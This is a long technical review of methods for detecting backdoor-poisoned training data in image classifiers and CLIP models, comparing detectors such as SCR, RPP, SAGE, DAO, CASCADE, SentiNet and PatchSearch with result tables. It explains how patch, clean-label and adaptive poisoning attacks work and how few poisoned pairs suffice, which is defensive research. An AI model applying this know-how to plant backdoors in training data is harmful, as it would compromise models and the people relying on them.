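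Cleaning with SCR removes the backdoor and barely changes overall accuracy. Accuracy on the target class is two to four points lower than with perfect removal, which is consistent with SCR also removing clean images from that class. The same loss may explain why attack success rates are even lower after SCR than after perfect removal, since a network trained on fewer examples of the target class is less likely to predict it by mistake.

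### The ranking changes with the dataset

The same BadNets attack produces a different order on the other two datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-100, 5% | Tiny ImageNet, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 98.2% / 1.02% | 99.4% / 0.52% | 100% / 0.06% |
| PSBD | 100% / 11.31% | 100% / 1.00% | 93.8% / 11.45% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 96.6% / 5.01% | 43.8% / 5.07% | 99.8% / 5.05% |
| Confusion Training | 95.2% / 4.00% | 77.8% / 0.97% | 100% / 0.67% |
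| SPECTRE | 94.8% / 0.05% | 82.8% / 0.90% | 50.8% / 0.50% |
| AGPD | 70.8% / 0.00% | 1.5% / 0.11% | 99.7% / 0.27% |
| Beatrix | 62.4% / 3.92% | 26.5% / 3.63% | 99.9% / 51.50% |
| FLARE | 7.0% / 0.20% | 88.1% / 0.00% | 100% / 0.00% |
| SCAn | missed | 95.6% / 0.00% | 99.8% / 0.00% |

AGPD's performance goes from mediocre to useless to excellent. FLARE and SCAn go from the bottom of the ranking to near the top, and both have fewer false alarms than SCR on Tiny ImageNet.

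Class size probably explains much of this. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned images make up only 9% of the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, a rate of 1% puts 1,000 poisoned images among 500 genuine ones, or two thirds of the class. On CIFAR-100, a rate of 5% puts 2,500 among 500, or 83%. These larger poisoned groups suit SCAn's two-way split.

The effect is severe for SPECTRE, although this isn't obvious from its true positive rates. On Tiny ImageNet, it flagged about 1,000 of the 1,500 images in the target class, including about 495 of the 500 genuine images and only 508 poisoned ones. Choosing 1,000 images at random would have caught about 667 poisoned ones. On CIFAR-100, its true positive rate of 82.8% is also slightly worse than chance, because flagging 2,500 of the 3,000 images at random would catch 83.3% of the poisoned ones. SPECTRE's robust estimates describe the majority of the class, and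 here the majority is poisoned, so the genuine images look abnormal.

SCR avoids this failure because it defines a normal image by the trusted references rather than by the class itself. However, its high detection rate on CIFAR-100 came with about 250 false positives. If these clean images all belonged to the target class, that class lost half its genuine images.

Yang and colleagues report that SCR caught at least 98% of the poisoned images in each of the 30 combinations of attack and dataset, while every other detector they tested failed on at least one attack in each dataset. But they ran these tests themselves and included only attacks that had succeeded more than 80% of the time.

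Yang and colleagues' results for SCAn are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to find source-specific triggers and reported near-perfect results. In Yang and colleagues' tests of a source-specific attack, SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class on all three datasets, even though the CIFAR-10 test used 1,000 attack images, as many as Tang and colleagues had used. The threshold may explain some of the difference, since Tang and colleagues had set theirs to catch 95% of the poisoned classes. SCR caught 99.8% of the poison in the same CIFAR-10 test, but its false positive rate was 5.94%, its highest in any test, and its precision was about 26%.

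### RPP: noise and unequal classes

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared a different set of detectors and asked what happens when some classes are much larger than others. Their own detector, Randomized Probability Perturbation, doesn't use feature vectors. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's output probabilities change:

score = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|.

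Here pₖ(x) is the probability that the network assigns to class k, εⱼ is the noise in the j-th copy of the image, and J is 3 by default. Triggers tend to survive noise better than an object's natural features do, so poisoned images should have low scores. The detector flags an image if its score is as low as the lowest 5% of scores from 100 clean images.

The experiments differ from Yang and colleagues'. Most of the rival detectors are different, the trigger labelled BadNets is a chessboard pattern that may not be a small patch, and the comparison tables list no poisoning rate. The adaptive patch attack is designed to make clean and poisoned images look alike in feature space. The blended version that Yang and colleagues tested does this partly with cover images, as source-specific attacks do.

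In the unequal version of CIFAR-10, one class has 100 times as many images as each of the other nine, and the attacker relabels images from the small classes as the large one. Each cell again gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Detector | BadNets, equal classes | Adaptive patch, equal classes | BadNets, 100 to 1 | Adaptive patch, 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 85.9% / 6.7% | 29.7% / 5.3% | 6.7% / 3.2% |
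| Activation Clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 91.7% / 6.6% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 4.6% / 0.1% |
| Confusion Training | 93.9% / 8.7% | 84.0% / 4.3% | 0% / 14.0% | 0% / 0% |
| TED | 100% / 2.9% | 88.4% / 10.3% | 76.9% / 9.3% | 50.5% / 20.0% |
| IBD-PSC | 99.4% / 4.5% | 92.0% / 10.1% | 85.4% / 12.0% | 58.9% / 16.6% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 92.2% / 6.0% | 100% / 9.2% | 66.1% / 15.9% |

TED tracks how an image's relation to other images changes from layer to layer, and IBD-PSC checks whether a prediction stays the same when the defender scales up the network's parameters.

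With equal classes, RPP is good on BadNets but not clearly the best, since TED catches slightly more poison with half the false alarms. If 1% of the dataset were poisoned, RPP's rates would give a precision of only 14%. On the adaptive patch, RPP has the highest true positive rate of the six detectors, but it beats IBD-PSC by only 0.2 points.

RPP's advantage appears when classes differ in size, because methods that depend on class statistics then fail. Lin and colleagues explain that a network trained on such data tends to predict the large class. Clean images from that class are therefore easy to fit even during Confusion Training, so a good fit no longer indicates that an image is poisoned. With a class ratio of only two to one, Activation Clustering's true positive rate on the adaptive patch fell to 20.7%, while RPP's was 87.4%.

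Yang and colleagues' main tests used datasets with classes of equal size. SCR might have trouble with very small classes, because finding 30 trusted references for a class of 50 images means checking a number of images equal to 60% of the class.

Confusion Training is the only detector in both comparisons, so its results can be used to check whether they agree. Its results on BadNets are close, at 95.2% and 93.9%. On the adaptive blended attack, Yang and colleagues report that it caught no poison on CIFAR-10, while Lin and colleagues report 86.7% on the same dataset with equal classes. A detector's score on the same attack can evidently depend on details such as the number of poisoned images, the cover images and the training settings. Comparing their tables would therefore be an unreliable way to rank SCR against RPP.

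Lin and colleagues also offer two guarantees. The first limits the false positive rate to 5% plus 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean calibration images, or about 6% with 100 of them. The measured rates for BadNets and the adaptive patch are consistent with this limit when the classes are equal. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, the rate was 19.6%. The guarantee assumes that the network responds to the calibration images as it does to the clean images under inspection. This may not hold, because the network has trained on the images under inspection and may respond to them more steadily than to new ones.

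The second guarantee is that RPP will always detect a poisoned image if the trigger is large enough. The proof doesn't seem to establish this. It assumes that the image's score is below a limit and derives a minimum trigger size. Guaranteeing detection would require proving the reverse, that a large enough trigger forces the score below the limit. The case for RPP therefore depends on its experiments.

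Attackers who know about a detector can also adapt to it. Yang et al. and Lin et al. both tested attacks aimed at their own methods. In one of Lin et al.'s tests, the attacker weakened the trigger and compensated by poisoning 10% of the data. With classes of equal size, RPP caught 99.7% of the poisoned images, with a false positive rate of 15.9%. When one class was 200 times as large as the others, it caught 46.5%. In the other test, a fifth of the triggered images kept their correct labels and carried extra noise, to make the network less certain about the trigger. RPP caught 90.0% with classes of equal size and 59.7% with the 200-to-1 imbalance.

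### SAGE: learning from known poison

SCR and RPP start from images that someone has verified as clean. *SAGE* also uses verified poisoned images, arguing that a person who inspects data closely enough to certify clean images will sometimes find poisoned ones. Its default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images.

SAGE doesn't train its feature extractor on the suspect data. It trains a network once on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together, then uses it unchanged on other datasets. For each suspect image, it computes

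g = Σⱼ exp(τ × similarityⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ × similarityⱼ),

where the sums run over the verified images, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The result is a weighted vote, and SAGE removes the image if g is at least 0.5. This avoids the problem of a throwaway model that fails to learn the trigger. On the other hand, nothing in the training makes the network pay special attention to the trigger, so detection depends on the poisoned images looking similar to a general-purpose network.

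The patch test in *SAGE* is harder than the BadNets test of Yang and colleagues, although both poison 1% of CIFAR-10 and use a ResNet-18. *SAGE* uses Wicked-BadNets, a clean-label attack in which the attacker stamps a patch on 10% of the target class, choosing images that contribute more to the backdoor. The results are for networks retrained after cleaning, so they measure how much of the backdoor remained rather than how many poisoned images each method caught.

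| Cleaning method | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| Activation Clustering | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| Confusion Training | 80.7% | 94.8% |
| SAGE | 27.2% | 94.9% |
| FLARE | 7.0% | 55.1% |

SAGE is the only method here that greatly weakens the attack and leaves a usable network. FLARE weakens the attack further, but discards so much data that the network is wrong on almost half of ordinary images. Even after SAGE, the trigger works more than a quarter of the time, which is still a serious backdoor. SAGE was also given two examples of the poison.

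SPECTRE's failure is surprising because it caught at least 97% of the poisoned images in three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 in Yang and colleagues' tests. Those tests gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images. That information may explain the difference, or the selected images may be harder to separate.

How a defender chooses the verified clean images also affects how many clean images SAGE removes. In tests of attacks without a trigger, which aim to change the prediction for one particular image, SAGE removed about 200 clean images when the verified set covered all classes equally and 1,500 to 2,200 when the set was a random sample.

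Verifying that trusted images are clean is a weak point. *SAGE* cites an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered features and correct labels. In the same study, five defences based on trusted data failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. SCR needs 300 trusted images for CIFAR-10, but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which is 6% of each of those two datasets. It was less accurate with fewer trusted images per class.

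If an attacker has poisoned 10% of a class and the defender picks 30 images from it at random, the chance that all 30 are clean is only about 4%. The defender therefore depends on the person checking the images to find the poisoned ones. If one stayed among the references, SCR could rebuild the trigger as part of the clean mix and subtract the signal it is meant to detect.

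## Searching a web-scraped dataset: the Conceptual Captions case

Most of the detectors described so far compare images that share a label. Many large datasets have no labels, only images from the web and their accompanying text. Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a standard research dataset, has about three million of these image-text pairs. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched this kind of data for poisoned images by measuring how isolated each image is in feature space. They also report that the original CC3M contains an unintentional backdoor.

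### Learning from captions

CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a feature vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the two vectors of a matching pair together and pushes mismatched ones apart. For image i in a batch, the loss is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A matching term does the same for each caption.

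In zero-shot classification, the trained model sorts pictures into classes it was never given during training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

A caption is free text, so it doesn't assign its image to a fixed class. Two pictures of the same dog may have captions with no words in common. Activation Clustering splits each class into two groups, and SCAn and SCR compare classes, so all three need class labels that captions don't provide.

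An attacker poisons this kind of dataset by stamping a patch on assorted pictures and giving them captions about the target. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found these captions by searching the dataset for ones that contained the name of the target class. Varied captions matter because, if every poisoned image had the same caption, training could reduce the loss by moving that caption's vector towards the images, which would leave the image network without a backdoor. With varied captions, it is easier for training to change how the image network responds to the patch.

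### Why so few poisoned pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 images in CC3M, or 0.01% of the dataset, and reached an attack success rate of 50% in zero-shot classification. They say earlier clean-label attacks on classifiers needed a poisoning rate of about 1%. Huang and colleagues describe attacks at 0.01% as almost perfectly successful, so the success rate evidently depends on the attack and the training settings.

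Carlini and Terzis explain this partly by the unusually large gap between how well models like CLIP fit their training examples and how well they do on new ones, so a few odd image-caption pairs can have a lasting effect. Nobody reviews the captions, so the attacker can freely use wrong ones.

The contrast with ordinary classifiers is smaller if one counts images instead of percentages. CC3M is 60 times as large as CIFAR-10, where Tran and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned images for a success rate of about 90%. Dataset size still seems to matter. When Carlini and Terzis tried to make a model misclassify one particular picture without a trigger, three poisoned pairs among three million worked 40% of the time, while the same share of a larger dataset, 15 pairs among 15 million, worked 20% of the time.

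The poisoned pairs are hard to detect because they make up such a small percentage of the dataset. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of CC3M flags 30,000 clean pairs, a hundred times the number of poisoned pairs, which is 300.

### Scoring how isolated an image is

Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images have much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones in the features of CLIP models trained on poisoned data. They could therefore detect the poisoned images with local outlier scores, which long predate their use on backdoors.

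These scores start from the k-distance, which is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large k-distance means that the point has few others nearby. But this alone is a poor sign of poisoning, because clean pictures of a rare subject are also thinly spread. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, compares a point's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

SLOF(x) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(x) / k-dist(o),

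where o runs over the k nearest neighbours of x. A score near 1 means that x is about as isolated as the points around it.

Suppose the features are one-dimensional, the clean images are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, a poisoned image is at 9, and k is 2.

| Image | Two nearest neighbours | k-distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
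| 9 (poisoned) | 3 and 2 | 7 | 5.25 |

The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are at 3 and 2, which have k-distances of 2 and 1, so its SLOF is (7/2 + 7/1)/2, or 5.25. If there were a group of clean images spaced 6 apart, those in the middle would have a k-distance of 6, nearly as large as the poisoned image's 7. Their SLOF would still be about 0.75 because their neighbours would be just as thinly spread.

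The second score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection or DAO, corrects for the number of directions in which the data vary around each neighbour:

DAO(x) = (1/k) Σₒ [k-dist(x) / k-dist(o)]^LID(o).

LID stands for local intrinsic dimensionality. Doubling the search distance roughly doubles the number of points found along a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. A ratio of distances must therefore be raised to the power d to give a ratio of densities. DAO equals SLOF when the LID is 1. With an LID of 2, the poisoned image in the table would score (3.5² + 7²)/2, or about 31. In a neighbourhood with an LID of 20, an image whose k-distance is only 1.2 times that of its neighbours scores about 38 under DAO. Its SLOF score would be 1.2, which is easy to overlook.

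### When poisoned images keep each other company

Carlini and Terzis found that in a backdoored CLIP model, the average similarity between two images with the trigger was about 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images. The poisoned images are therefore close together, which seems to contradict the detector's reliance on their being isolated.

A poisoned image's score depends on how many other poisoned images are in the pool where the detector looks for neighbours. In the toy example, adding two more poisoned images at 9.1 and 9.2 gives the one at 9 two very close neighbours. Its score falls from 5.25 to 1.5, below the scores of the clean images at 0 and 3.

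The same would happen in CC3M if a detector with k = 16 searched all three million images for neighbours. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image could easily have 16 of the other 299 poisoned images nearby. A random batch of 2,000 images would contain only 0.2 poisoned images on average at that rate, so nearly all of a poisoned image's neighbours would be clean and far away. At 0.5%, the batch would contain about ten poisoned images, still fewer than 16. At 5%, it would contain about 100, so a poisoned image could have enough close poisoned neighbours to escape detection.

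Density scores, unlike k-means or the top singular vector, should work best when poison is rare. A defender who expects more poison can increase k or use smaller batches.

### How well the scores find patches

Huang and colleagues report that density scores detect CLIP backdoors easily, while existing detectors of poisoned images fail. They estimate that cleaning a dataset the size of CC3M takes under 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, or about one GPU-hour. This presumably excludes training the CLIP model that supplies the features. Carlini and Terzis needed roughly 10,000 GPU-hours on older hardware to train 96 such models, or about 100 each. If the defender was going to train the model anyway, the check adds little computation, but retraining on the cleaned data requires a second run.

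Two groups tested the detector again in 2026 and got opposite results. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.5% of CC3M and compared several methods. The table shows their results for BadNets and for a label-consistent attack, in which the captions should already match the images. "Clean flagged" is the share of clean pairs a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch every poisoned pair.

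| Method | BadNets: clean flagged | BadNets: AUROC | Label-consistent: clean flagged | Label-consistent: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 99.5% | 0.579 | 69.9% | 0.586 |
| SafeCLIP | 52.6% | 0.834 | 67.5% | 0.565 |
| CLIPScore | 34.1% | 0.996 | 40.3% | 0.786 |
| DAO | 2.1% | 0.953 | 18.9% | 0.827 |
| CASCADE | 3.5% | 0.9999 | 11.5% | 0.945 |

SafeCLIP restricts which images and captions a model may learn to connect. CLIPScore measures how well a caption fits its image. Chen, Li and colleagues propose a detector called CASCADE.

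DAO has the lowest false positive rate against the patch attack, even in a paper that promotes a competing method. Cleaning with DAO reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 57.9% after cleaning, compared with 58.7% without any defence.

The two BadNets figures for DAO cannot both be right. If a detector catches every poisoned pair while flagging 2.06% of the clean ones, the other 97.94% of clean pairs score below every poisoned pair, so its AUROC must be at least 0.979. The AUROC in the table is 0.953. One figure may come from a different run or set of scores. Both suggest that DAO is a useful detector, but its exact false positive rate is uncertain.

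Even the better false positive rate, 2.06%, would produce many false alarms. If 0.5% of CC3M were poisoned, the dataset would contain 15,000 poisoned pairs, and the detector would also flag about 61,500 clean ones, for a precision of about 20%. If 0.01% were poisoned, precision at the same false positive rate would be about 0.5%.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same detector, called Detect-CLIP in the paper, caught 4.8% of the poisoned pairs in a patch attack and flagged 4.95% of the clean ones, which is no better than picking pairs at random. Across 19 attacks of different kinds, it caught 7.4% on average.

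The gap may come from the source of the features. Li and colleagues study filtering before any model has trained on the suspect data, and their own method uses a ready-made CLIP model. If they also ran Detect-CLIP on features from such a model, that model would never have learned the trigger, and a small patch would barely change an image's feature vector. Alternatively, the neighbour pool may have contained too many poisoned images. Either problem could reduce the detector's performance to chance without contradicting the results on CC3M. But a defender shouldn't assume that the scores work with any available CLIP model.

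### Using the captions as well

The density scores above use only the images, but an ordinary patch attack also gives the poisoned images wrong captions. CLIPScore checks for this mismatch by measuring how far apart the image and caption vectors are. In the patch test by Li and colleagues, it caught 97.4% of the poisoned pairs and flagged 4.55% of the clean ones.

The results from Chen, Li and colleagues fit this. CLIPScore's AUROC of 0.996 on BadNets means nearly all poisoned pairs have unusually poor captions, but catching the last few requires flagging a third of the clean data. A few patched pictures probably match their new captions by chance, and many clean web captions describe their pictures badly. When the attacker leaves matching captions in place, the AUROC falls to 0.786.

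CASCADE adds a second step. It first predicts a caption vector from each image and looks for pairs where the real caption fits the image much worse than the predicted one. It takes the 100 most suspicious pairs as a reference set and then asks which other captions resemble theirs, since poisoned captions tend to be about the same target. For a caption t, the score is

A(t) = 1 − average cosine similarity between t and the reference captions.

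A low score suggests that a pair is poisoned, so CASCADE keeps a pair only if its score is high compared with the scores of the reference captions. Chen, Li and colleagues prove a limit on how often this rule lets a poisoned pair through. The proof assumes that an undecided poisoned pair is statistically interchangeable with the reference pairs, which is doubtful because CASCADE chose the reference pairs for being the most extreme. Still, the method held up fairly well when the attacker optimised the trigger to suit the target and wrote varied descriptions, with the average AUROC falling from 0.987 to 0.939.

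For each image-caption pair, TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues propose, finds the ten most similar images and checks whether their captions resemble the pair's caption. It then finds similar captions and checks whether their images resemble the pair's image. It also looks for phrases that recur among suspicious pairs. It caught every poisoned pair in the patch test, with a false positive rate of 4.5%, about the same as CLIPScore's.

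Recurring phrases and mismatched neighbourhoods are hard to see when poison is rare. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of BadCLIP++, an attack designed to be stealthy, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of the data in clean single-source datasets and 20% in a clean mixed-source one. These are serious weaknesses for a dataset like CC3M, where an attacker may need to poison only 0.01% of the data.

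### The birthday cake

Researchers who study attacks usually take a public dataset, treat it as clean and add their own poison. *CleanCLIP* (2023), an earlier paper on defending CLIP models, explicitly assumes that its copy of CC3M, downloaded in January 2022, is clean. Huang and colleagues ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poison.

The suspicious images included pictures of a birthday cake, whose caption the project page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, gives as "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". A repeated picture with a repeated caption has the same structure as poison, since one visual pattern always appears with one text. A model might learn to connect the pattern and the text so strongly that the pattern overrides whatever else is in an image.

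To test this, Huang and colleagues worked backwards from a released model. They used these samples to construct a trigger for the cake caption. They added the trigger to every picture in the ImageNet validation set and had the model classify each picture into one of the 1,000 ordinary classes or an extra class described by the cake caption. The model assigned 98.8% of the pictures to the extra class.

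This shows that the pattern works, but not that the cake pictures in CC3M are the reason. The model was trained on Conceptual 12M, a larger collection of web images and captions, so the pictures could only be responsible if they were in that dataset too. More importantly, an optimised pattern can push an ordinary image classifier towards a chosen answer even if nobody has poisoned its training data. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the same procedure works much less well for other captions.

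A stronger test would be to train one model on data that includes the cake pictures and another on the same data without them, then try the trigger on both. If it worked equally well on both, the pictures would not be the cause. The 2026 re-tests measured how well the detector finds planted poison, so they neither support nor weaken the cake finding.

It is still plausible that accidental triggers exist. Web pages repeat stock pictures, logos and watermarks along with the same text, and a few hundred copies would match the number of poisoned images Carlini and Terzis needed. Training works the same way whether or not someone repeated a pattern on purpose. Khaddaj and colleagues made the same point with their example of cats in hats.

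The detector flags repeated images whether or not they are likely to act as a backdoor. On CC3M, it flagged the cake image but also placeholder images, which some websites return when the original picture is gone. The dataset keeps the old caption, so the same grey box may appear with captions about football, weddings and kitchens. These pairs should be deleted because their captions are wrong, but they are unlikely to act as a backdoor because the placeholder isn't associated with any one subject. To distinguish them from the cake image, someone has to check whether the captions resemble one another, as the pictures do.

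## SentiNet and PatchSearch: testing the region that drives the prediction

Huang and colleagues tested the birthday cake pictures by adding a trigger to other images. SentiNet and PatchSearch apply a similar test to every image. Both find the region that most influences the network's prediction, paste it onto other images and count how many of their predictions change to match the original image's. A trigger should change most of them, whatever else is in the picture, while a small ordinary detail, such as the rim of a wheel, should rarely do so.

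### Grad-CAM: which part of the image matters

A saliency map scores each part of an image by how much it contributes to the network's answer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a common way to compute one, which both SentiNet and PatchSearch use.

In the networks they studied, each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns are complex enough to represent parts of objects and its grids still record where those parts are. The method has four steps.

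1. Run the image through the network and take its score y for the class of interest, before the network converts scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every number in every feature map, meaning how much the score would change if that number rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map Aᵏ to get the map's weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells in the map.
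4. Add up the maps using these weights and replace negative totals with zero, so that the heat map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose there are two feature maps, each with 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to a sticker and has a 4 in the bottom-right cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of 0.5. The second responds to a curved edge and has a 2 in each top cell, zeros in the bottom cells and a weight of −0.25. The weighted sum is −0.5 in each top cell, 0 at the bottom left and 2 at the bottom right. After step 4, only the bottom-right cell is above zero, so the heat map points to the sticker. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because those cells probably support other classes.

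The heat map has the same resolution as the layer it comes from. In the VGG network, it has 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a block of about 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. Grad-CAM therefore shows roughly where a trigger is but not its outline. Covering one part of the image at a time and measuring how much the class score falls gives similar maps but takes far more computation, because the network has to process every covered version. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

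### SentiNet's cut-and-paste test

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) is designed to check images as they arrive at a working classifier, not to clean a training set. It looks for any pattern that covers a small, connected part of an image and fools the classifier on many different images. These patterns include backdoor triggers and adversarial patches, which are optimised to fool a network that has no backdoor.

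SentiNet computes the Grad-CAM heat map for the predicted class and keeps every cell above 15% of the maximum. The resulting region may be too large. In a face-recognition network, for example, it can cover both the trigger and the face. To narrow it, SentiNet divides the image into segments, classifies each segment separately and takes the two most confident predictions that differ from the original. It computes heat maps for those two classes and subtracts them from the first. If one of them covers the face, subtracting it leaves mainly the trigger. SentiNet tests both the original region and the narrower versions.

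It then pastes each region onto a set of clean images, 100 in the experiments, and counts how many the network assigns to the suspect image's class.

### Why the count is not enough

A large region can change the network's prediction by covering the object in the clean image. If someone pastes a whole face over another person's photograph, the network will probably recognise the pasted face even if it has no backdoor.

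SentiNet therefore makes a second measurement. It fills the same region with an inert pattern, usually random noise, pastes it onto the clean images and records the network's average confidence. Confidence stays high if the region is small, because the object remains visible, and falls if the region is large, because the noise hides the object. The following made-up figures show how the two measurements work together.

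| Region pasted onto 100 clean images | Images that change to the suspect image's class | Average confidence with noise in the same region |
|---|---|---|
| Small trigger | 95 | 90% |
| Small ordinary detail | 4 | 90% |
| Whole face | 90 | 30% |

Only the trigger scores high on both the count and the confidence measurement. The count alone would also flag the whole face, and the confidence measurement alone is not enough to separate the trigger from the ordinary detail.

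SentiNet takes both measurements for known clean images, plots them against each other, and fits a curve along the upper edge of the points. It flags an image that lies too far beyond this curve. The defender needs no examples of attacks to set this boundary.

### SentiNet's results

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three published networks, counting only attacks that had fooled the network.

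| Network and attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, trigger planted by modifying a finished network | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road signs, backdoor planted through poisoned training data | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Video of a banana beside a printed adversarial patch | 93.7% | 9.8% |

SentiNet did worst on the only network with poisoned training data, a road-sign detector released by Gu and colleagues whose trigger was a yellow flower. The flower fooled the network on 134 of 145 stop signs, and SentiNet caught 114 of these. It also flagged 19 of the 145 stop signs without a flower. Chou and colleagues blame the coarse heat map, which had 12 by 12 cells, compared with 16 by 16 in the face network. Larger cells bring more unrelated material into the region. This explanation is plausible, but they did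 not test it by changing the grid.

These rates would be a problem in a training set. If 1% of the images were poisoned and a detector had a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 13.1%, only about 6% of the images it flagged would be poisoned. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends using patch locators as one layer of a larger defence, followed by deeper inspection.

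SentiNet is also slow for this purpose. Chou and colleagues report that it takes about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly to divide the image into segments. At that speed, checking 127,000 training images would take about 88 hours.

### PatchSearch: the same test without labels

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) adapts the cut-and-paste test to search an unlabelled training set. In self-supervised learning, a network learns to turn images into feature vectors without using labels, for example by producing similar vectors for two altered copies of the same picture. A developer can then train a simple classifier on those vectors with only a few labelled images.

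An attacker can exploit this process by stamping a patch on pictures of the target class, as in clean-label poisoning. The network learns to associate the patch with that kind of picture, and a classifier built on the network inherits the backdoor.

Without labels, Grad-CAM has no class score to start from. PatchSearch instead groups the images into clusters and uses each image's similarity to the centre of its cluster as the score. The heat map then shows which part of the image accounts for its place in the cluster.

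1. Train a self-supervised network on the suspect images.
2. Divide the images' feature vectors into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
3. Pick two images at random from each cluster. For each one, compute the Grad-CAM heat map and cut out the 60-by-60-pixel square with the highest values.
4. Paste the square onto 1,000 test images and count how many move to the cluster that the square came from. This count is the image's poison score.
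5. Give each cluster the highest score among its sampled images and discard the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the remaining clusters until none are left.
7. Rank all the scored images and take the squares from the top 20.
8. Train a second network, the poison classifier, to recognise images that contain one of these squares. Run it on the whole dataset and delete every image it flags.
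9. Train a new self-supervised network on what remains.

The test images in step 4 come from the suspect dataset and need not be clean. PatchSearch picks images close to their cluster centres because a pasted square is less likely to move them to a different cluster by accident.

### A worked example of the score

Suppose there are four clusters and ten test images. Cluster A contains many pictures of rottweilers with a patch. One picture sampled from A yields a square that contains the patch. When this square is pasted onto the test images, eight move to A, one moves to another cluster and one stays where it was. The score is 8 because only moves to A count. The second picture sampled from A has no patch and yields a square showing the dog's ear, which moves one test image.

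| Cluster | Scores of the two sampled images | Cluster score |
|---|---|---|
| A (rottweilers, many with the patch) | 8 and 1 | 8 |
| B (laptops) | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| C (lobsters) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| D (geese) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

PatchSearch discards D and samples two more images from each of the others. Each cluster's score is the highest score among its sampled images, because one successful patch is enough to make the cluster suspicious, even if its other images are clean.

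Because of this pruning, the search scores only a small fraction of the images. With 1,000 clusters, it scores 2,000 images in the first round, 1,500 in the second and 1,125 in the third. The total over all rounds is about 8,000, or 6% of the dataset that Tejankar and colleagues used. On four graphics processors, the search took 1.5 hours, compared with about 16 hours to train the network.

PatchSearch needs the poison classifier because its search covers only a sample of the images. Even when Tejankar and colleagues scored every image, ranking by score alone sometimes gave poor precision. They create poisoned training examples by pasting the top squares onto images from the dataset at random positions and in varying sizes. The unaltered images serve as clean examples, although some contain the real trigger. To limit the errors this causes, PatchSearch leaves out the images with the highest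 poison scores, stops training early and averages the predictions of five classifiers.

### Before and after filtering

The main tests used ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes. The trigger was a 50-by-50-pixel patch at a random position, covering about 5% of the picture. Poisoning 0.5% of the dataset meant stamping the patch on half the pictures of the target class, and poisoning 1% meant stamping it on all of them. The results are averages over ten target classes. ViT-B is a larger type of network than ResNet-18, and BYOL and MoCo-v3 are self-supervised training methods.

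| Result | ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 0.5% | ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 98.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 58.8% | 48.3% | 59.5% |
| Attack success rate, no filtering | 42.0% | 34.5% | 51.2% |
| Attack success rate after filtering | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
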